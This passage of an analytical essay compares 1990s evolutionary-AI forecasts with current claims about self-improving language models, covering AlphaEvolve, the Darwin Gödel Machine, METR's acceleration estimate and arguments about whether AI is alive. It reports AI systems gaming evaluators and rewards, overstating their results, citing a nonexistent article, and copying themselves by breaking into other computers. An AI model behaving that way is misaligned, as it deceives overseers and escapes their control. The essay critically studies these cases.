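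Davis complained that DeepMind had not disclosed how much human time or how many attempts the successes took. Later work suggests that they took considerable human effort. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that a good formulation, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could decide whether it succeeded or got stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that users who applied it to encryption software still had to supply instructions, starting code and an evaluator.

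AlphaEvolve would fail Yampolskiy's test for evolved software because the test allowed no human help. It produces programs far more advanced than any he found in 2018, but its language model could already write programs before evolution began.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve, like an ordinary genetic algorithm, improves its candidates but mostly keeps the same procedure for altering them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to evolve the candidates and the procedure together in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

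The candidates were coding agents, each made up of a language model and ordinary software that gives it instructions and tools, such as a text editor. The model never changed during the experiment, but the agent could rewrite the software around it.

In each round, the system chose a parent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring. The parent examined records of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its code. The new agent tried 10 programming tasks, and 50 more if it could still edit code. The most promising agents were tested on 200 tasks. Every agent that still worked stayed in the archive, however low its score.

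After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. Such a gap is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. The improvements were practical, such as viewing part of a file at a time, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

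Two comparisons tested whether the design mattered. In the first, only the original agent made changes, and scores rose early and then nearly stopped rising. In the second, the system kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change held back every later agent. The full system beat both. Its best agent on SWE-bench had ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their own parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

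Some of the gains also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The surrounding software made a large difference, even though all the programming ability came from the model.

This system comes closer than any other evolutionary system so far to the feedback required for runaway self-improvement, because better agents also made better changes. But Zhang and colleagues fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not improve the language model. One run took about two weeks, and the researchers did not know whether a longer run would have kept improving. They also assumed that skill on coding tests indicated skill at self-improvement.

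Later systems loosened some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. This addresses the condition Altenberg identified in 1995, that selection works only if good parents tend to have good offspring. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents goes further by letting the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

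Other successors were simpler. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a shape, at a total cost of $28. Its system was a single script that kept only the best program so far and called the model once per round. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that more conventionally kept a population of programs, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

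### Evolution compared with plain sampling

If a simple script can set records, perhaps the language model accounts for most of the success. One way to test this is to ask the same model for many separate programs and keep the best, without evolution.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first was independent sampling. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores. The paper compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second method did so on six. The table below shows four of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.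 Higher is better except in the first row.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples shown earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn problem | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

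How people posed a problem often mattered more than which search method they used. On the uncertainty inequality, all the methods improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with its usual advice, but in only one of three without it.

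Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so small differences mean little. On the problem of touching spheres, none of the $20 searches came near AlphaEvolve's 593, which is a reason not to dismiss evolution. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so we can't tell from the table how much of its lead came from evolution. The comparison is unlikely to be biased against ShinkaEvolve, because Risi worked at Sakana AI, the company that developed it.

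A fair comparison also has to give evolution and independent sampling the same budget. Users pay for language models by the token, a short piece of text. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and others from the archive, so each candidate costs more than an independent sample, which needs only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that it costs about six times as much. Studies that gave both methods the same number of candidates had therefore given evolution about six times the budget.

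Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary methods with sampling on five tasks, giving each method the same number of tokens. Evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It was 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The researchers thought repeated editing helped on this task, whereas on the others a fresh attempt was nearly as good. These margins probably understate evolution's advantage, because sampling had almost stopped improving when the comparison ended and evolution had not.

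They also removed programs that scored well without doing the task. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions efficiently. The top-scoring program scheduled only three, but the evaluator accepted it and gave it five times the baseline score. In one run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick. Sims's creatures had exploited errors in his simulated physics in the same way. Using a language model that is skilled at programming does not prevent the problem. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same team found that the ranking of evolutionary methods could also depend on the number of runs. On one task, the method that ranked last with a single run ranked first with forty.

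The most informative comparison, *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), included methods between pure sampling and full evolution. Each method had 600,000 tokens, worth about $4, for each of 40 programming-contest problems. In the refinement methods, the model tests a program, receives the results and any error messages, and revises the best version so far.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
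|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, reimplemented | 27 | 1,402 |
| Independent samples | 96 | 1,426 |
| AIDE, which expands a tree of programs | 47 | 1,429 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| FlashEvolve, short chains that build on the best program | 41 | 1,542 |
| Short chains that each start from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |

Revision clearly helped, but keeping an archive did not. ShinkaEvolve filled nearly half of each prompt with programs meant to inspire new ones, so it could run few tests, and it also gained less from each test. FlashEvolve, the team's own method, did no better than short chains that started afresh. Xu and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance, which makes the result more convincing.

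A chain of revisions is a minimal form of evolution, since it varies one candidate and keeps the better version. The simplest hill climber had similarly beaten a genetic algorithm on the Royal Road. But a revision also uses more information than a score provides. When Xu and colleagues withheld error messages and the results of individual tests, the model's chance of fully repairing a faulty program on its next attempt fell from 52% to 36%, though the final scores were not clearly different.

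Records of complete runs also suggest that evolution contributes fairly little. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The winning program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, while Hillis's sorting networks had evolved for thousands of generations. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

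Removing the language model hurts performance much more than removing evolution. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) tested a traditional program-evolution system, equipped with hand-made building blocks, on a simulated game of tag. The system explored what the paper called a "minuscule" range of programs, with almost no variety. This was one game and one traditional system, but the result fits the long record of evolved programs that stayed small.

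The method that succeeded in the 2020s is very different from the blind variation and selection that Hillis and Ray had in mind. In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, most of the intelligence comes from a language model already trained by gradient descent on human writing. Evolutionary search then applies that intelligence to a particular problem. People still choose the problem and write most of the scoring, so these systems do best where a program can check the answer.

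### Open-endedness and superhuman AI

Some researchers think AI research has yet to apply evolution's larger lesson. In 2019 Jeff Clune, later a senior member of the Darwin Gödel Machine team, proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for their own network designs, learning methods and training environments. He suggested they might be the fastest route to general AI. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the stronger claim that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI.

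As Zhang and colleagues summarise the definition, a system is open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. Random noise is always new, but nobody can learn anything from it, and a ticking clock is easy to learn but never new. Science meets both conditions because each discovery is a surprise that people can come to understand. Hughes and colleagues argued that a superhuman AI would have to keep making such discoveries, and that training on a fixed collection of human data would not be enough.

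On this definition, the claim is plausible, but it supports evolutionary methods less than it may seem to. An AI that surpassed human science would presumably surprise people with things they could learn from, so it would count as open-ended even if it had been trained by gradient descent. Even if superhuman AI must be open-ended in its results, engineers may not need an archive, a population or any other feature of evolution to build it.

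There is also no working example of the kind of algorithm Clune wanted. Lehman and Stanley were sympathetic to the idea, but Lehman and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that every demonstration had slowed down and stopped. They called this weak open-endedness and suspected that artificial worlds run out of possibilities. They suggested letting agents add inventions to their world so that one could prompt another, as the door made the key worth inventing and the key led to the lock pick. Their robots did not test this theory, because no robot invented anything that other robots could use.

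Systems built on language models have not clearly solved the problem. Gideoni and colleagues called the open-endedness of these systems "confined", because the systems search within a formulation that people have fixed, and changing the formulation often matters most. In an interview with *Der Spiegel* (2026), Yang similarly objected that people still decide which part of the code current self-improving AI should improve, whereas a truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence. Yang added that AI was not yet good enough at judging its own results. Hyperagents and similar systems let the AI make some of these decisions, but a system that can edit its own search procedure still needs a way to tell whether an edit improved it.

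Investors have nevertheless put a lot of money into the idea. In January 2026 Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, spoke about his new company devoted to self-improving AI, saying "AI is code, and AI can code" (Axios, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026). The company, Recursive Superintelligence, launched publicly in May with $650 million in funding, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It had fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). Socher's co-founders include Tim Rocktäschel, previously of Google DeepMind. Freya Pratty of the news site Sifted also lists Clune as a member of the team.

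In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Recursive predicts that the fastest path to superintelligence will be AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It plans to begin with AI that improves AI and then move on to other sciences. This revives two of the 1990s claims, that an evolution-like process is the practical route and that it will accelerate on its own once started.

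Socher's slogan omits the billions of numbers that hold most of a language model's ability. Nobody wrote these numbers, and an agent can't usefully edit them line by line. The code that trains and runs the model is fairly short, but a system that changed the training code would have to train a new model to find out whether the change worked. Zhang and colleagues left this step out of the Darwin Gödel Machine because it would have taken too much computing. A full test of a new way to train a large model can take months, whereas Hillis could test a sorting program in milliseconds.

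## The same arguments made about large language models

Large language models owe little to evolutionary search, but people now make the same arguments about them that the forecasters of the 1990s made about evolving programs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called today's AI "a real and mysterious creature" in a speech published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). William Haseltine, a former professor at Harvard Medical School, went further in *A New Form Of Life* (Haseltine, 2026) and declared it alive. Five arguments appear in both periods:

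| Argument | Earlier version | Recent version |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing will be enough | Farmer and Belin, 1990: computers match the brain in about 2025 | Clark: no technical obstacle in sight, given the resources |
| A mind will emerge from simple parts | Hillis, 1988: evolution may produce an empty mind, ready to learn | Clark: training grows things too complex to design |
| The makers will not understand the result | De Garis, 1996: evolution can build brains that nobody understands | Clark: developers do not fully understand their own systems |
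| Machines that improve machines will run away | Hillis, 1996: computers help to design faster computers | Clark: AI improves parts of the next AI |
| The machines are a new form of life | Langton, from 1987: a program with the right form is alive | Haseltine: AI reproduces, varies, undergoes selection and uses energy |

Some critics see the latest claims as a repeat of earlier ones. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, compares AI in the 20th and 21st centuries. Haigh argues that in both, people applied the name AI to an arbitrary collection of technologies only loosely connected to human thought. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted general superhuman intelligence within a decade. In 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI expected it within four or five years and Elon Musk within one or two, and Musk's deadline is now close. Haigh was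 comparing language models mainly with symbolic AI, so the hype evidently doesn't depend on the method.

Haigh also thinks the name "AI" makes the claims easier to believe. If someone warned that "large language models will kill us all", people would ask how, but everyone has seen films in which an artificial intelligence does it. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) attributes the field's long history of bold predictions to vague core concepts, the worldviews of the people involved and the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI.

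These are reasons to distrust a forecaster's confidence, but a forecast can fail for decades and then come true. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley learned that a computer could do 500 multiplications a second and imagined machines that would work as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Brooks (1988), in *AI: great expectations*, used this as an example of unwarranted hope. When he republished the column in 2025, he conceded that machine stenographers and translators now existed. By his figures, they run on computers about a hundred billion times as fast as those of 1949. He still thought Berkeley could not have known if or when they would arrive.

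### Growth in computing power

Farmer and Belin compared the speed of a computer with the supposed speed of a brain. Clark doesn't need that comparison, because he extrapolates from past AI results. He had watched more computing produce better image recognition, then a program that beat the best human Go player, then the GPT models. "I do not see technical blockers in front of us," he said. He expected AI companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing for training in 2026, up from tens of billions in 2025. Clark has a commercial interest in the forecast because his company sells AI, but the spending is at least a sign that the companies believe it.

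In 2002 Ray objected to Kurzweil that somebody would still have to organise all that computing power. The objection was strong when nobody had a program that became generally more capable on a bigger machine, but developers now have one, so on this point the objection is out of date. The "scaling laws" that Clark mentions relate a network's prediction error to its size, its data and the computing used to train it. Developers can measure this relationship on small networks before they pay for large ones, whereas Hillis had no small thinking machine to extrapolate from.

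Under scaling laws, steady progress requires very large increases in computing. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by a fifth. Halving the error would then take about 1,300 times as much computing, and halving it again would take another 1,300-fold increase. Researchers also can't predict from a steady fall in error which abilities will appear, so they can't use it to date the arrival of general AI.

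Recent forecasts have a better record than those of the 1990s. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) scored 18 months of them. The public and the "superforecasters", people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were almost the only forecasters who overestimated it, though only slightly. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

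De Garis never came near his numerical target, whereas models passed Todd's figure months early and by a wide margin. The test scores don't depend on Todd's motives, though he had some reason to look for forecasts that were too low, because he had been accused of hype for an earlier article.

But eighteen months is a short time, and a test score is much easier to predict than general AI. Farmer and Belin were about right on hardware. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence by 2030, which is four years away.

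### A mind from simple parts

Artificial-life researchers hoped that complicated behaviour would emerge from simple parts without a designer specifying it. Clark describes AI training similarly, as "more akin to something grown than something made". In his account, the developer supplies the right starting conditions and a scaffold, and something grows that no one could have designed.

Jack Cowan complained that artificial-life researchers relied on accidental likenesses. Haigh makes a similar complaint about language models, which he thinks produce pastiches of human writing. An answer can therefore read like reasoning when no reasoning has taken place.

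He tested this on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a swap. The first choice is wrong two times in three, so swapping wins two times in three. ChatGPT explained this correctly. Haigh then wrote six versions of the problem, each with a word or two changed so that swapping would no longer help. ChatGPT recommended swapping in all six. In one of them, the host offered the door he had already opened to reveal a goat, and ChatGPT said that switching to it gave a two-in-three chance of winning the car.

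This is a good kind of test, because a small change of wording can show whether someone has understood a puzzle or memorised the answer. But it covers only one puzzle and a model available in 2024, and later results make the general conclusion hard to defend. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, equivalent to a century of continuous work by one agent.

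The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up that method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen the work. This dispute doesn't affect other cases. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. One of them disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges always connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed verification in Lean, a proof-checking program.

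A model can't copy a proof from its training data if nobody has written that proof before, and a checked proof is valid however it was produced. Cowan's objection no longer works against the claim that large networks of simple parts can solve hard problems. The same evidence counts against Brooks, who wrote in 1988 that neural networks couldn't be expected to solve the world's problems. He doubted that a single principle would explain intelligence and expected researchers to work out a large collection of separate processes one by one. One broad method has since covered translation, programming and mathematics, though Brooks was still calling generative AI a "maelstrom" of hype in 2025.

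These results don't rescue the evolutionary part of the old argument, since the networks learned by gradient descent.

The likeness problem also remains serious for claims about awareness. Clark reported that signs of "situational awareness" had jumped in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared this to a newly made hammer remarking that it was a hammer. Unlike a hammer, a network learns from human writing, which contains a great deal about AI, so it could learn to produce such remarks with or without any awareness. Clark grants this, and says his fears and policy ideas would be the same if the model were only playing a part. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Mathematical proofs are evidence only of ability, so they can't settle that question.

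### Systems their makers do not understand

De Garis and Kelly saw it as an advantage that evolution could produce things nobody understood. Clark fears the same lack of understanding. He says developers are growing "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand", and that each larger system proves more capable in tests.

De Garis's circuits stopped improving at a fairly small size. Gradient descent has largely removed that obstacle, and engineers now use it to train networks with billions of parameters without knowing what most of those parameters do. De Garis was right that people could build useful systems without fully understanding them, but he chose the wrong method.

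The other old difficulty, familiar from Sims's virtual creatures, is that a score rewards whatever it measures, and this has carried over to language models almost unchanged. In 2016 Clark and Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, described a program at OpenAI that was learning to play a boat-racing game. It earned points by running over a barrel. The boat never finished the race because the program could score more by circling back to the barrel, hitting walls and catching fire on the way. Clark says there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a confusing reward for being helpful. The mechanism is the same, but the fault is much easier to discover by watching a boat go round in circles than by reading millions of plausible answers.

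Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can judge very complicated AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. Kauffman had admitted the same about artificially bred systems. Tests can indeed miss such failures, since a system that passes 10,000 independent tests without one could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million uses would bring about 300 failures.

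Zeki Doruk Erden, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, accepts the complaint and looks to biology for a remedy. Erden's *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares today's AI with the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that combined natural selection with genetics. Biologists later added the study of how bodies develop, and Erden thinks AI needs a comparable addition. A related paper by Erden and Faltings (2025) appeared at a conference on evolutionary computation.

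Erden's first criticism is that a network trained on one task and then on another loses its ability to do the first, because the new training rewards only the new task. Mixing in old examples prevents this, but the set of old examples keeps growing. The second is that a trained network has no comprehensible parts, so an engineer can't repair one component or connect what the network has learned to an ordinary planning program. Erden wants systems that keep upgrading their own knowledge, and argues that these would turn the singularity from "speculative futurism into a grounded prospect".

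The problem of understanding is real, but Erden exaggerates the problem of forgetting by calling current methods "completely incapable" of adding new knowledge to old. In fine-tuning experiments by Abdi and colleagues, a model trained on arithmetic puzzles with reinforcement learning kept its score on an unrelated test. Erden also uses evolution differently from de Garis, who wanted it so that nobody would have to understand the brain. Erden looks to biology for a design that people could understand.

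### Machines that improve machines

Hillis's loop, in which computers helped to design faster computers, sped up only the hardware, while Clark's also includes the software. In October 2025 Clark said that AI had been useless for AI development about four years earlier and had sped up programmers only marginally about two years earlier. By the time he spoke, AI was writing substantial pieces of the code used to train its successors. He said this was not yet self-improving AI.

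A year later, METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

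The main evidence was an index of general capability, on which the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would still be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

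Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

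Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This public version was more modest than the private version of the same document, which put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

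This is far stronger evidence of a feedback loop than anyone had in the 1990s. A runaway, however, requires each acceleration to cause another, and the evidence doesn't yet show that. If the speed of progress doubles every year, four years bring 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 years' worth of progress at the original pace. If the speed doubles once and stays there, they bring 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. The two cases are identical through the end of the second year, which is about as far as METR's measurement goes.

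The work AI can't do limits how much it can speed up research. If people still have to do half of the research at their old speed, making the other half instantaneous only doubles the overall pace. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but two experiments from 2026 suggest where one might be.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

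Julian Togelius, a New York University professor with a background in evolutionary methods, ran the other experiment. Togelius (2026) described it to colleagues on a mailing list in *Where we're at*. He asked Anthropic's Claude Code to think of an idea for a paper on AI in games, do the experiments and write it up without interruption, which took about an hour. He found the paper boring but saw no major errors, and thought it had a decent chance of acceptance at a conference. He worried that anyone could now produce a hundred such papers for the next deadline.

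Peter Mawhorter, another member of the list, replied with eighteen faults, then admitted he had invented most of them to show how much work it takes to check such a paper. The real faults included a reference to an article that didn't exist, statistics that were nearly impossible given the reported numbers, and claims that contradicted one of the paper's own figures. Mawhorter argued that the bottleneck in research is human understanding, and that careful checking could use up all the time the machine had saved. The paper was about MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that keeps a grid of varied solutions, so a language model had produced a passable imitation of research in evolutionary computation.

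One paper and one training method are a small sample, and both experiments tested AI working largely alone. METR measured a company in which skilled people chose the questions and judged the answers. AI could well double the speed of such a company and still be poor at having the ideas. The main uncertainty about a runaway is whether AI will remain poor at this, and informed people disagree about it. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, a relatively slow forecast that still falls within the working lives of most people now developing AI.

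### A new form of life

Haseltine defines life by four properties: reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment. He argues that AI systems have all four and are therefore alive. He answers the objection that AI depends on human machinery by saying that every living thing depends on something. A virus's genome does nothing on its own, but inside a cell it directs the cell's machinery to copy it. In his view, AI depends on data centres as viruses depend on cells. Jarle Breivik makes a similar claim in the Norwegian-language *Kunstig intelligens er en ny form for liv* (2026) and urges people to stop thinking of AI as technology.

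Langton had likewise argued that life doesn't depend on a particular material. Haseltine's definition is too broad. It would cover a spreadsheet program, since a company copies the program, releases new versions, keeps the ones that sell and runs them all on electricity, yet few people would call a spreadsheet alive. The comparison with viruses also leaves out that a virus makes the cell copy it, whereas operators normally copy a language model because they want another copy.

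Haseltine calls the new life an "inevitable result" of the laws of the universe, beginning with the strong nuclear force and gravity. Those laws produced stars and heavy elements, which computers require. But they also hold on planets where nothing evolved, so they show at most that AI is possible.

Biologists and others have objected to this style of argument. In *Darwin in the machine* (2025), Selin Nugent examined it in evolutionary computing, artificial life and the study of existential risk. She found that researchers sometimes go beyond borrowing ideas from evolution and describe AI as a non-human species under the same pressures as organisms. She asks them to be clearer about where the analogy stops and to work with other disciplines, because such stories affect how the public sees both AI and evolution. The biologist PZ Myers complains more bluntly in *Biology don't care* (2026),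 on Pharyngula, that AI advocates use evolutionary ideas in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way".

This criticism weakens Haseltine's case, which is based on biology, but it doesn't affect METR's figures or a proof in Lean, which don't use biology as a premise. Much of the dispute over the word "life" has no practical consequence, since a model would do the same things under either description.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in 2026 that AI might evolve outside human control. Critics cannot easily accuse them of knowing no biology, since Szathmáry developed the theory of major evolutionary transitions with John Maynard Smith, himself a critic of artificial life. The three distinguish breeding, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem, in which selection happens by itself. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that nearly all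 present cases are breeding, because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage, as they do with domestic animals.

Boudry's point doesn't answer Haseltine, since a dairy cow is alive, but it does bear on whether AI systems are dangerous. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich write that intelligent aliens might be selfish and hungry for power because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive. Systems that people breed for usefulness have not been through the same competition, so the argument would apply to them only if they went feral.

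Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to do so. They concede that this is not yet a result of evolution. They invoke the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. This principle would support acting early even if the danger were quite unlikely, so it isn't evidence that the danger is close. The Conversation's *The evolution of AI* concludes that AI could become a major evolutionary transition, but that the present signs also occur in ordinary evolution.

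A commenter on Boudry's essay cites computer viruses as a natural experiment. They have spread since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and have not taken over the internet. This is only partly reassuring, because viruses improved mainly when programmers rewrote them, as Farmer and Belin had noted, and a language model could do that rewriting itself. Nobody has yet observed a population of such programs surviving and evolving in the wild. If such a population did survive, results from Tierra suggest that selection would first favour whatever copied itself fastest, and intelligence would spread only where it helped a program find machines or avoid removal.
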